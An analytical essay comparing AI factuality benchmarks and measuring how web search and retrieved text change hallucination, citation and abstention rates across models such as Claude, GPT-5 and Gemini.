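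| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 1.9% | 34.9% | 63.9% | 12.6% | 23.5% |

Claude 4.5 Opus scores 43 points higher on the Search test than on the Parametric test, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores almost the same on both. These differences don't measure how much search helps, because the two tests use different questions. Each Parametric question has a single fact from Wikipedia as its answer, such as the boiling point of triphosgene. Many of the Search questions require several steps, such as finding the sum of the birth years of three Olympic boxers identified only by their nationalities and the events they took part in.

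The researchers also filtered the two sets differently. For Parametric, they kept only questions that five openly available models all got wrong from memory. For Search, they dropped every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, and in two of the four subsets they kept only questions that Gemini models had failed even with search. Filtering with Gemini models probably lowers Gemini's scores on the Search test relative to other companies' models. Gemini 2.5 Pro would almost certainly score much lower than 63.9% on the Search questions if it had to answer them from memory, so its similar scores on the two tests are not evidence that search doesn't help it.

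On the Search questions, these models gave wrong answers 10% to 24% of the time even though they could search, compared with at most 5% for GPT-5-thinking on SimpleQA. When Claude 4.5 Opus did not find the right answer, it declined to answer 63% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 35% of the time and otherwise gave a wrong answer.

Cheng and colleagues report one comparison with and without search on the same questions. They made two-step questions by replacing a name with a description. A question about John Lennon's birthplace, for example, might become one about the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse. The Gemini models of the time answered 30% of these correctly without search and 38% with it. Search reduced failures by 11%, compared with at least 84% on SimpleQA.

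Accuracy should drop somewhat when a question needs two lookups. If each succeeds 90% of the time, both succeed only 81% of the time. But 38% is far lower, and newer models do much better. Two-step questions make up about half of the final FACTS Search set, on which Gemini 3 Pro scores 83.8% with an average of 3.4 searches per question. The earlier result therefore seems to reflect weak search by those models more than a lasting limit of search.

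Scores on both tests have risen only modestly since then. In March 2026, The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the leader on both, with 78.9% of Parametric questions and 85.6% of Search questions answered correctly. Each score is about two points higher than Gemini 3 Pro's, which is not much more than the margin of error.

### Rare entities and changing facts

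Search helps most with facts that a model is unlikely to have memorized. *When Not to Trust Language Models* introduced PopQA, a benchmark of about 14,000 questions on subjects whose popularity the researchers measured by Wikipedia page views. The larger models of 2022 answered more questions correctly than the smaller ones did on popular subjects, but hardly more on obscure ones. Retrieval helped most on the obscure subjects. It could lower accuracy on the most popular ones, because a misleading passage sometimes led a model to give a wrong answer when it would have been right without retrieval. The researchers got better results by retrieving only when the subject was unpopular enough.

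A little arithmetic explains why the same retriever can help on one group of questions and hurt on another. Let b be the share of questions the model gets right from memory, f the share of its failures that retrieval corrects, and h the share of its right answers that retrieval spoils. The change in accuracy is

(1 − b)·f − b·h.

Suppose that retrieval corrects 60% of the model's failures and spoils 10% of its right answers. For obscure subjects, where the model might know 20% of the answers without retrieval, accuracy rises by 46 percentage points. For famous ones, where it might know 95%, accuracy falls by 6.5 points because there are few failures to correct and many right answers to spoil. If f is the fraction of failures corrected and h is the fraction of right answers spoiled, retrieval breaks even when the model already knows f/(f + h) of the answers, or about 86% in this example.

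Better search raises the accuracy a model must already have before retrieval does more harm than good. If retrieval corrects 89% of failures and spoils only 1% of right answers, it helps overall unless the model already knows about 99% of the answers. But models have memorized far more since 2022, so there are now more questions where retrieval can't improve the answer but can spoil it.

Search also helps with facts that change. *FreshLLMs* (2023) tested models on 600 questions, some with answers that change often and some based on false premises. Models of all sizes did poorly on both kinds without search, and adding search results to the prompt raised accuracy substantially. This agrees with what Lewis and colleagues found when they swapped one year's Wikipedia for another's.

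The newer benchmarks contain many rare facts but very few that change. OpenAI required SimpleQA's answers to be stable and available by the end of 2023. Cheng and colleagues kept a FACTS Search question only if three people agreed that its answer was unlikely to change within five years, and the Parametric questions ask for fixed facts or specify a date. A benchmark with changing answers would need constant maintenance. But because SimpleQA leaves them out, the large gains on it come almost entirely from obscure facts that a model could in principle have memorized, and not from events after its training, such as a recent election.

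### The closed-book baseline in late 2026

Search has fewer fabrications to remove as models recall more facts and guess less. The Wizwand leaderboard *Knowledge Retrieval on SimpleQA* lists February 2026 scores of 74.0% for Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and 69.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. It doesn't specify whether search was off, but it probably was, because the 54% it lists for Gemini 2.5 Pro is close to the 55.3% that Haas and colleagues measured without tools on their version of the test. A model that gets 74% right from memory leaves at most 26 wrong answers per hundred questions for search to correct, compared with 61 for GPT-4o.

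These baselines also matter in practice. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT can browse the web by default, but many developer requests to its models do not use browsing.

AA-Omniscience is a more recent benchmark that tests models without documents or tools. Jackson and colleagues built it from authoritative sources on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. When it launched in November 2025, the best accuracy was 39%. By autumn 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 68% on Artificial Analysis' revised version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The true improvement is probably larger, because the firm removed questions that had become too easy.

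The benchmark's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 gets about 68% of the questions right and has a net score of 46, so it is wrong on about 22% and declines or partly answers the other 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon has a higher net score, 54, and gives a wrong answer on only 11% of the questions it doesn't get right, so it gets about 59% right and 5% wrong, and declines or partly answers more than a third.

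Without search, Gemini 4 Carbon gives wrong answers to about the same share of questions as GPT-5-thinking with search does on SimpleQA. The comparison is loose because the questions are different, but it shows that a model can reach a low rate of fabrication by declining questions it would probably get wrong. This approach leaves many more questions unanswered.

Adding search would therefore affect the two models differently. Suppose it corrected 85% of each model's failures, roughly as it did on SimpleQA, and corrected wrong answers and abstentions at the same rate. Per hundred questions, Claude Fable 5.1 would give about 19 fewer wrong answers. Gemini 4 Carbon would give only about 4 fewer, but it would answer around 30 questions that it now declines or answers only in part. The real gains might be smaller, since AA-Omniscience tests specialist knowledge that may be harder to find online.

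A model's memory still matters when it can search. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model needs some background knowledge to write a good query, for example to recognize what an acronym stands for. It also has to realize that it needs to search. They suggest that a model such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, which got only 16% of their questions right but had a hallucination rate of 26%, may be well suited to working with tools because it can tell which questions to look up. The models that Wei and colleagues tested in 2024 consistently overstated their confidence. An overconfident model that decides for itself when to search may skip the search on questions where it is confidently wrong.

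## Long answers with and without search

Search also reduces fabrication in long answers, but the gain varies much more than on short questions. In biographies, search cut the share of false claims by 73% to 86% for five OpenAI models. In long, cited answers about law, research, medicine and coding, it halved one leading model's hallucination rate, cut another's by 29%, and made no measurable difference in two cases. The results vary partly because the questions differ and partly because evaluators differ in what they count as an error.

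### From an answer to a list of claims

Most long answers mix true and false statements, so evaluators break them into atomic claims, each asserting one checkable thing. Suppose a biography of Michio Sugeno contains the sentence "He received the award in 2010 for his work on fuzzy logic." An extraction model would turn this into two claims that make sense on their own: that Sugeno received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and that he received it for work on fuzzy logic. Evaluators check each claim separately because the date could be right even if the reason is wrong.

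Many researchers check claims with SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), a program released with the LongFact benchmark in 2024. As Fan and colleagues describe it, a model writes a Google query for each claim and uses the results to write the next query. After five rounds, it decides whether the results support the claim. SAFE uses only the short extracts in Google's results, so it can reject a true claim if the evidence is in a table or footnote, or accept a false one if an extract is ambiguous. In one test, it rejected an accurate claim about what a physics review covered because the extracts described the review only in general terms.

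An error rate per claim also doesn't measure how much an answer tells the reader. A model that makes ten safe statements scores better than one that makes forty informative statements and gets two wrong. Fan and colleagues try to limit this problem by randomly sampling five claims from each answer, which keeps long answers from dominating the total, but a model could still lower its error rate by being vaguer.

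### LongFact and FActScore

OpenAI tested its GPT-5 models and two older models on three sets of prompts, with and without web browsing. In LongFact-Concepts, the models explain broad concepts in detail. In LongFact-Objects, they answer questions about specific people, places and other things, and in FActScore they write biographies of notable people. o3 listed the claims in each answer and checked them on the web, including those in answers written without browsing. The table shows the percentage of claims with errors, first without browsing and then with it.

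| Model | LongFact-Concepts | LongFact-Objects | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1% → 0.7% | 1.4% → 0.8% | 3.7% → 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.9% → 0.6% | 1.8% → 0.8% | 3.7% → 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 0.9% → 0.9% | 3.1% → 1.9% | 7.8% → 2.1% |
| o3 | 5.9% → 4.5% | 7.9% → 5.1% | 24.2% → 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 2.3% → 3.1% | 9.6% → 4.1% | 37.7% → 5.1% |

On FActScore, browsing reduced the error rate by 73% for each of the GPT-5 models, 76% for o3 and 86% for o4-mini. This is close to the effect of search on SimpleQA, probably because a biography consists largely of short facts, such as dates, places and job titles, which a web page can supply one at a time. On LongFact-Concepts, the reduction was only 36% for gpt-5-thinking and 24% for o3. Explaining a broad concept relies more on material that appears on thousands of pages and that a model has usually retained.

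Without browsing, OpenAI found that o3's error rate was four times as high on biographies as on broad concepts. With browsing, o3's measured error rates were all between 4.5% and 5.7%, and gpt-5-thinking's were between 0.7% and 1.0%. Search removed most of the extra errors on subjects that are hard to remember, and the remaining error rate depended much more on the model than on the subject. On all three sets, o3 with browsing made more errors per claim than gpt-5-thinking did without it. On SimpleQA, by contrast, even the small GPT-4o mini with search easily beat gpt-5-thinking without it. Accuracy in long answers therefore depends less on access to the facts than it does in short answers, and more on how reliably the model uses them.

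The only increase in the table is for o4-mini on LongFact-Concepts. It may be noise, or browsing may have led the model to add specific details, some of them wrong, to explanations it could already give reasonably well.

The lowest rates are hard to interpret. The drop from 1.1% to 0.7% for gpt-5-thinking is one claim in 250, and a checker that wrongly failed one true claim in 200 would add about half a percentage point to both figures. The checker also uses the web, which may favor models that browse, because a model may copy a mistake from a web page and the checker may then find the same page and pass the claim.

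These rates can depend heavily on the test settings. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), OpenAI first announced a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, then changed it to 2% on launch day. It also changed the rate for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would reflect its best estimate of the available models' performance. The correction lowered Astra's reported rate by 2.2 points, nearly as much as the 2.7 points by which browsing lowered gpt-5-thinking's rate on FActScore.

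Browsing reduces false claims by a larger proportion than it reduces answers that contain one. It cuts the error rate per claim from 3.7% to 1.0%, a drop of nearly three-quarters. If errors are independent, the chance that a biography with 50 claims contains at least one error would fall by only about half, from 85% to 39%.

### How HalluHard works

Fan and colleagues created HalluHard partly because LongFact had become too easy. Without browsing, GPT-5 models got only about 1% of their claims wrong on LongFact. HalluHard has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding.

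Most of the legal questions come from the set that Magesh and colleagues used to test legal research tools, and 50 imitate past California bar exams. One asks whether a court should admit testimony that the defendant mentioned plans, the night before an assault, to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. GPT-5-mini wrote the research questions from the abstracts of papers, half with 5 to 30 citations and half with more than 1,000. The model also wrote the medical questions, using published guidelines.

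HalluHard uses older papers and guidelines so that the models could have seen them in training. It therefore mainly tests whether search helps with details that a model has seen but not retained, rather than with recent events.

The model is instructed to cite a source for its factual claims. Another model plays the user and asks a follow-up question after each of the first two answers, so each conversation contains three answers. Because the follow-ups depend on the earlier answers, they differ between the same model with and without search, and only the opening question is the same for both.

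An automated judge based on GPT-5-mini then looks for the cited source. It can run up to five rounds of searches and, unlike SAFE, can open full web pages and PDFs. It selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words, and gives one verdict on the reference and another on content grounding. A single wrong detail in the citation, such as the year, counts as a reference failure, and partial support counts as a content-grounding failure. Either failure makes the claim a hallucination. The judge does not penalize a model for expressing uncertainty.

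In law, research and medicine, the researchers tested each model on 100 conversations per field, which gave up to 1,500 claims. For coding, they used all 200 conversations and judged each answer as a whole, failing it if it contained even one nonexistent package, installation command or function.

The researchers compared the judge with the two postgraduate students who checked ten answers by hand. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content verdicts. The judge matched their consensus on 87.9% of content verdicts and 97.0% of reference verdicts, while SAFE matched it on 81.8% and 94.0%. The judge also found seven valid claims that at least one of the students had missed. In law, one person reviewed 100 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 94% of the reference verdicts and 86% of the content verdicts. The reviewer could see each decision before assessing it, which may have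 raised the agreement.

### What search changed on HalluHard

Fan and colleagues ran two models with and without search, using the default search settings. They did not test Gemini with search because their judge could not open the links Gemini returned. The open-weight models they tested had no built-in search.

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 without search | With search | GPT-5.2-thinking without search | With search |
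|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Claude Opus 4.5's fabrication rate ranged from 26% to 86% across fields without search, but only from 29% to 33% with it. How much search helped therefore depended almost entirely on how badly the model did from memory. GPT-5.2-thinking's rate still varied widely with search, from 16% in coding to 53% on research questions.

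The coding figures count whole answers and the others count cited claims, so the averages mix two kinds of rate. With coding excluded, search lowers Claude's average from 71.5% to 30.6%, a relative reduction of 57%, and GPT-5.2-thinking's from 60.9% to 45.7%, a relative reduction of 25%.

The judge's mistakes could hide part of the effect. Suppose it passed 12% of bad claims and failed 12% of good ones, roughly the rate at which it disagreed with the students. Claude's measured drop on research questions, from 84% to 30%, would then mean a true drop from 95% to 23%. The true error rates could be quite different if the judge is stricter with one kind of answer.

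Both models date from late 2025. GPT-5-thinking, released four months before GPT-5.2-thinking, had an average rate of 64.8% without search. The newer model's rate without search was 11 points lower, and adding search lowered it by another 15.6 points. If models have continued to improve at recalling sources, there are now fewer errors for search to remove on these questions.

### Law and coding

The rate was 2.1 points higher with search for GPT-5.2-thinking on law and 3.3 points higher for Claude Opus 4.5 on coding, but chance could easily explain both increases. Even if every claim and every answer were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 3.4 points in law and 5 points in coding.

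In law, the amount of reasoning GPT-5.2 did before answering made more difference than search. Without search, its rate was 46.4% with reasoning off, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. The table uses the medium setting, and the model did better at low or high without search than at medium with search. There is no clear reason for medium to be worse than low, so the results may vary by several points from run to run.

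One reason for the small gain may be that bar-exam questions often test rules and leading cases that many web pages discuss. Without search, GPT-5.2-thinking made less than half as many errors per claim on these questions as on research papers, so search had less to correct. Some of the remaining errors are the judge's mistakes, which better search for the model wouldn't prevent. In one case, the judge rejected a genuine citation to a 2003 federal appeals court decision because it could not confirm the page numbers.

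The wording of the coding questions can lead a model to fabricate. One task is to name five Scala libraries that implement a particular method of keeping a cluster of computers in sync. A model that can name only three real ones may make up two more to complete the list, but it could use search to look for others or to check that the ones it names exist. Search seems to have helped GPT-5.2-thinking, whose rate fell in all four programming languages, most sharply in Python, from 30.0% to 11.3%.

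Most of Claude's increase came from Elixir, a less common language, where its rate rose from 23.3% to 32.0%. Its rate in R stayed at 30.0%. The default settings let a model answer without searching, so Claude may have searched less often for coding questions. GPT-5.2-thinking's results show that search can help with this kind of error.

### Invented references in literature reviews

Invented references are a particular problem in literature reviews, where the references are much of what the reader wants. Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do*, which reprints reporting from *Nature*, gives results from the researcher Akari Asai. Without internet access, 39% of GPT-5's citations were made up or had incorrect details. That was half GPT-4o's rate, which implies that GPT-4o got more than three-quarters wrong. Most AI systems for literature reviews can check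 citations against academic databases, but GPT-5 could not do so in this test.

In HalluHard, search cut Claude Opus 4.5's reference failures on research questions from 38.6% of claims to 7.0%, a relative reduction of 82%. GPT-5.2-thinking's fell by 77%. Both reductions are similar to the gains on SimpleQA and FActScore, which makes sense because a reference is made up of short facts. A single search result often shows the title, authors and year, and the model only has to copy them.

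At a rate of 7%, a review that cites 60 works would still have about four faulty references. Not all of these would be invented, because the judge is strict about details. For example, it rejected a reference to a real 1992 physics education article because the reference gave the last page as 644 instead of 645, although a human annotator accepted it. The judge disagreed with the students on 3% of reference verdicts, which is large compared with a failure rate of 6% or 7%. The share of invented works with search is therefore probably lower than these figures.

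### Real sources that do not support the claim

Content-grounding failures fell too, but the two models differed much more.

| Research questions | Claude Opus 4.5 without search | With search | GPT-5.2-thinking without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference failures | 38.6% | 7.0% | 28.1% | 6.4% |
| Content-grounding failures | 83.9% | 29.5% | 73.8% | 51.6% |
| Content-grounding failures among claims with a sound reference | 74% | 24% | 64% | 48% |

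Under the judge's rules, a claim whose reference fails also fails on content, so the middle row includes the reference failures. The last row removes them by subtracting the reference failures from the content-grounding failures and dividing the result by the share of claims with a sound reference.

GPT-5.2-thinking's share of claims with a real but unsupportive source was nearly constant, but the last row shows that this is weaker evidence for the changed-error view than it seemed. Without search, 72 of every 100 claims had a sound reference, and 46 of those 72 lacked support. With search, 94 had a sound reference, and 45 of those lacked support. Search increased the number of claims with real sources, but it also raised the chance that such a source supported the claim from 36% to 52%, so the number of unsupported claims with real sources barely changed. For Claude, that chance rose from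 26% to 76%.

Search made citations more reliable in both ways for both models, but nearly half of the genuine sources that GPT-5.2-thinking cited still did not fully support its claims.

Fan and colleagues think the two models differed because they chose different sources. Claude cited encyclopedias and similar pages far more often, while GPT-5.2-thinking more often retrieved research papers, many of which are available mainly as PDFs, which neither model could open. Encyclopedia articles are usually ordinary web pages that a model can read in full, so they are easier to cite accurately.

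If this explanation is right, Claude's lower rate doesn't necessarily mean its answers were more useful. Someone who asks about a research method may prefer to see the original paper. HalluHard gives no extra credit for a better source, so a model can lower its rate by citing pages that are easy to read. The explanation also suggests that letting GPT-5.2-thinking open PDFs would remove some of its remaining errors.

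### Does asking for citations inflate the error rate?

One could object that HalluHard is unfair to models without search. They have to cite sources from memory, sometimes down to the page, and the judge can fail a claim over a small mistake in the reference. A model with search can copy those details from a web page. So the benefit of search might come mostly from a citation task that nobody would sensibly give to a model without search.

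The last row of the table partly tests whether faulty references explain the gains from search, because it excludes every claim with a faulty reference. Among the remaining claims, search reduced content-grounding failures by 67% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 24% for GPT-5.2-thinking, compared with reductions of 65% and 30% in their overall hallucination rates on research questions. Faulty references therefore explain little of Claude's relative gain and only a modest part of GPT-5.2-thinking's.

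But the requirement may cause content-grounding failures as well. For example, one HalluHard question is about how survival analysis, a set of methods for studying the time until an event such as death, handles incomplete observations. A capable model can probably explain this correctly from memory. It then has to cite a paper for each statement, and it may choose a real paper on the subject that doesn't make that exact point. The judge would count this as a hallucination even though the explanation is true.

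Without search, gpt-5-thinking made errors in 1.1% to 3.7% of its claims on LongFact and FActScore, but in 87.3% of its claims on HalluHard's research questions. Most of the HalluHard errors are more likely to be bad citations than false statements about the subject. The HalluHard questions are harder, and a conversation with three answers gives more room for mistakes. But half of the questions come from papers with more than 1,000 citations, so difficulty alone probably doesn't explain so large a gap.

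The coding results also bear on the objection, because in coding the judge checks for nonexistent code, not for supporting citations. Search halved GPT-5.2-thinking's rate in coding and made no clear difference to Claude's. Claude's large gains all came in fields where its claims needed citations, as one would expect if the objection were right. GPT-5.2-thinking's largest relative gain, however, was in coding.

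A direct test would ask the same questions without requiring citations and check only whether each claim was true. Fan and colleagues attached the citation instruction to every question, so their results can't separate the two effects. The objection seems right about the rates without search, which shouldn't be read as the share of false statements. It is weaker for the rates with search, because the models could look up what they cited and readers will generally expect the citations to support the text.

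### Errors carried across turns

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose from the first answer to the later ones. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own mistakes. A model processes the whole conversation each time it answers, so it may reuse a false reference from an earlier answer as if it were established.

To test this, they counted how many of the incorrect references in first answers to research questions appeared again in later answers. GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of 166, or 20%, GPT-5.2-thinking repeated 19 of 152, or 12.5%, and Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256, about 4%. All seven models in this count worked without search.

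Some errors carry over, but these numbers seem too small to explain the whole increase, at least for Claude. The judge checked only five claims per answer, so it probably missed some repeats. A false statement can also cause errors in later answers even if the same reference doesn't appear again.

The follow-up questions may be another cause. The model that plays the user is told to ask specific, focused questions, which in law or medicine are likely to require more obscure details than the opening question. In coding, where rates fell over the conversation, the opening request was for a whole program and later ones tended to be for a fix to one function, which left less room to invent code. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to ask the same question at different points in a conversation, with and without an earlier mistake in view.

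Carried-over errors also affect the measured benefit of search. A model that avoids a false reference in its first answer cannot repeat it in the next two. Because HalluHard averages over three answers, the benefit it measures may include later errors that search prevented indirectly. A test with single questions would not measure that part of the benefit.

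## When search finds too little or finds something false

If the text that search returns lacks the answer, the model should decline or search again, but in one test leading models of 2024 gave wrong answers to between 15% and 40% of such questions. If the text contains a false answer, models often repeat it, sometimes in place of a correct answer they would have given from memory. Telling a model to abstain helps a great deal when evidence is missing but much less when it is false, because a page with a false answer can still appear to answer the question.

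### What makes a context sufficient

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines whether retrieval systems go wrong because they find too little or because models misuse what they find. It defines a context, the text given to the model, as sufficient for a question if some answer is plausible given the information in that text. Incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory text is insufficient.

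A relevant passage may still be insufficient to answer the question. Rashtchian and Juan (2025) give an example in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, a post about the same study. Their example question is about which laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage on the usual causes of a 404 error is relevant but doesn't name a laboratory, while one that places the room at CERN is sufficient.

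The definition doesn't refer to the correct answer, so a system can check whether a passage is sufficient before it responds. But a passage can be sufficient and still be wrong. The room 404 story, for example, is widely regarded as a legend.

The researchers labeled 115 pairs of questions and contexts by hand, choosing hard cases, in which the context often mentioned the right person or thing without answering the question. Given instructions and one worked example, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the human labels 93% of the time. Checking whether the reference answer appeared in the context matched them 81% of the time.

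Joren and colleagues then used Gemini to label larger benchmarks. In FreshQA, the set of questions from *FreshLLMs*, 77% of questions had sufficient context, even though people had picked the source pages. In Musique, whose questions each combine two to four facts, only 45% did. Joren and colleagues did not try to optimize retrieval, so these figures don't show how often a good search engine would find sufficient context.

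### How models respond to too little text

Of the 115 hand-labeled questions, 63 had sufficient context and 52 did not. The last two columns of the table combine the results for both groups.

| Model | Wrong, sufficient text | Wrong, insufficient text | Declined, insufficient text | Wrong overall | Share of wrong answers that came with insufficient text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% | 18.3% | 90% |
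| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% | 13.9% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% | 26.1% | 70% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 19.2% | 73.1% | 18.3% | 48% |
| Gemma 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 55.8% | 29.6% | 53% |

These samples are small. Claude's 3.2% is two wrong answers, and its 36.5% has a margin of error of about 13 points. Still, every model declined at least half of the questions the text didn't answer, but also got a good number of them wrong.

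Models can also answer correctly when the text is insufficient. On the larger benchmarks, the leading models did so for 35% to 62% of such questions. Sometimes they answered from memory alone, and sometimes they combined a fact from the text with one from memory. A system that declined whenever the text was insufficient would lose all of these correct answers.

### Better retrieval or better reading

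The overall error rate is the average of the error rates when the retrieved text is sufficient to answer the question and when it isn't, weighted by how often each case occurs. This breakdown can show whether better retrieval or better reading of the retrieved text would prevent more errors.

A hypothetical system finds sufficient text for 80% of questions. It answers 5% of those questions incorrectly, and 50% of the rest. Its overall error rate is 0.80 × 5% + 0.20 × 50% = 14%. Four of those 14 percentage points come from misusing the text it found, and the other ten come from not finding enough.

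| Change to the invented system | New error rate | Points saved |
|---|---|---|
| Search finds sufficient text for 90% of questions | 9.5% | 4.5 |
| Search always finds sufficient text | 5% | 9 |
| Errors with sufficient text fall by half, to 2.5% | 12% | 2 |
| The model never misuses sufficient text | 10% | 4 |
| Errors with insufficient text fall by half, to 25% | 9% | 5 |

Better retrieval reduces errors more here because the error rate is 50% when the text is insufficient and 5% when it is sufficient. Each additional percentage point of questions with sufficient text therefore lowers the overall error rate by 0.45 points. If a model already declines reliably when the text is insufficient, the gap between the two rates is small, and better retrieval mostly turns abstentions into correct answers.

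The real models differ in this way. If search had found sufficient text for all 115 questions, and the models had handled the new text as well as the old, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error rate would have dropped from 18% to 3%. GPT-4o's would have dropped only from 14% to 13%, although its share of correct answers would have risen from 56% to 83%. If search had stayed the same but the models had used sufficient text perfectly, GPT-4o's error rate would have dropped to 7%, and Claude's would hardly have changed.

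### Is too little text worse than none?

Joren and colleagues report that models decline to answer less often when they have retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstentions fell from 84% of questions to 52%, Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 19%, and GPT-4o's only from 34% to 31%. Retrieval is supposed to let a model answer questions it would otherwise decline, so these drops alone aren't evidence of harm.

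Rashtchian and Juan report a more worrying result for Gemma, Google's smaller open model, which gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. But the first rate covers a whole benchmark, while the second covers only the questions for which retrieval fell short, and those may be harder.

Harder questions can't explain the whole gap, though. Questions with insufficient text made up 55% of Musique and 23% of FreshQA. Even if all of Gemma's errors without context had been on those questions, its error rate on them would have been about 18% on Musique or 45% on FreshQA, well below 66%. So insufficient text probably did make Gemma guess more. But 66% is high for Gemma, which got 35% of the hand-labeled questions wrong when the text was insufficient.

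A larger test on newer models found the opposite effect. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested 27 models using a copy of the *Minecraft* wiki from 31 March 2025. They asked 700 questions that the copy could answer and 300 about things added to the wiki later. On those 300, the models correctly said they lacked the information 17.1% of the time without retrieval and 56.4% of the time with one search. The increase was statistically significant in 38 of the 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting.

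Whether insufficient text makes a model more or less cautious depends partly on how cautious it was without retrieval, which helps reconcile the two studies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro declined most or all questions without retrieval, so their abstention rates had little room to rise. The models in DeclineCraft rarely declined without retrieval, and passages that plainly lacked the answer seem to have made some of them more careful.

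Even with retrieval, the models in DeclineCraft failed to admit ignorance on 44% of the unanswerable questions. One question was how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The correct number is 4, but the old wiki had no page on the item. Llama 3.3 70B answered 8 without retrieval, while Qwen3 32B, with retrieval, replied that the item does not exist and so provides 0 points. Thakur and colleagues call Qwen's reply a premise denial and count it as a failure, because the model had no grounds for ruling out a newer item. A user who asks about a new law could likewise be told that it does not exist.

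Among the open models, the larger ones answered more of the 700 answerable questions correctly. But neither newer nor larger models were significantly better at abstaining when they couldn't answer, which fits the guessing view.

### Near misses

A model is more likely to guess when the text it retrieves comes close to the answer than when the text omits the subject. *CLADE* (2026) compares pages that omit a fact with pages that give only its general category. For example, a page might narrow an illness down to bacterial pneumonia without identifying the kind. Given such a page, all five models tested chose a specific kind rather than abstaining.

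Qwen2.5-7B abstained 83.8% of the time when the page omitted the fact, but only 55.3% of the time when the page gave the category. For OLMo 2, the figures were 45.0% and 18.1%. Part of the difference is because the facts in the second group drew more wrong guesses even without a page. Compared with each group's abstention rate without a page, pages that omitted the fact raised abstention by 28.5 points on average, while pages that gave the category raised it by 14.7, about half as much. These models have only 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the effect could be weaker in the best current models.

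Near misses may also explain an odd result in DeclineCraft. Adding query rewriting and reranking, two standard ways to improve retrieval, made all 12 models tested less likely to answer "I don't know." So did retrieving ten passages instead of five. Better ranking brings up passages closer to the subject, which helps if the answer exists but makes a guess more likely if it doesn't.

Extra passages can lower accuracy even when the model also receives a passage that contains the answer. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) gave models a correct document either alone or with four others on similar subjects. The extra documents lowered Claude Opus's accuracy from 93.9% to 84.3%, and GPT-4o's from 94.1% to 92.2%.

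### When the text contradicts the model's memory

ClashEval tested which answer a model gives when a document contradicts what the model remembers. Wu and colleagues wrote nearly 1,300 questions on drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. They asked each question first without a document and then with one. They also altered the answer in the document, multiplying numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moving years by up to a century, and replacing names with similar or absurd ones. For the tennis player Sandy Gumulya, the variants included "Sandra Gumulya" and "Sandy Bubbleyumya".

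When GPT-4o's own answer was right and the document was wrong, it gave the document's answer 60.8% of the time and its own 32.7% of the time. Claude Opus gave the document's wrong answer only 31.3% of the time. When the model's own answer was wrong and the document was right, both models gave the document's answer about 90% of the time.

Models were less likely to adopt a document's false value the further it was from the answer they gave without the document, and the more confident they were in that answer. For example, when asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg without the document. The unaltered document gives 30 mg. When the document was altered to say 300 mg, GPT-4o still answered 20 mg, but when it was altered to say 45 mg, GPT-4o answered 45 mg. Subtle errors are therefore more likely to reach readers, who are also less likely to notice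 them.

The researchers told models in this test to answer using the retrieved text, so a model that repeated a false value was partly following instructions. When the instruction invited the model to use its own judgment, it relied on the document less. The rates also don't measure how often documents on the open web are wrong, because the researchers falsified most of the documents they used.

Earlier studies had disagreed about whether models follow their memory or the text they are given when the two conflict. Setiawan (2026) recounts in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* that a 2021 experiment found models kept answering from memory when researchers swapped names in a passage. A 2024 study attributed this to crude edits and found that models readily accepted coherent text that contradicted their memory.

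Setiawan's own experiment compares missing and false evidence on the same questions. In the false version, one passage names the wrong person, such as the actress Anne Archer instead of the singer Tami Lynn, and the other four passages don't contain an answer. Setiawan told three small models to abstain if the text was insufficient. They answered at most 3% of questions when the answer was missing, but 41.6% when given the false passage. Of the answers given with the false passage, 63% repeated the planted error and only 3% were correct.

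The models also had instructions to use only the passages, and nothing in them contradicted the false one. A careful person who followed those instructions and didn't know the song would have made the same mistake. The instruction to abstain prompts the models to check for missing information, and in this case nothing appears to be missing.

### Outdated and planted pages

The most ordinary false source is an outdated page, which was true when someone wrote it. One FreshQA question is how many food allergens require labeling in the United States. The answer has been nine since 2023, when sesame was added. An older page that lists eight would count as sufficient context, and a model faithful to it would answer wrongly. Lewis and colleagues' test with an out-of-date copy of Wikipedia showed how large this effect can be.

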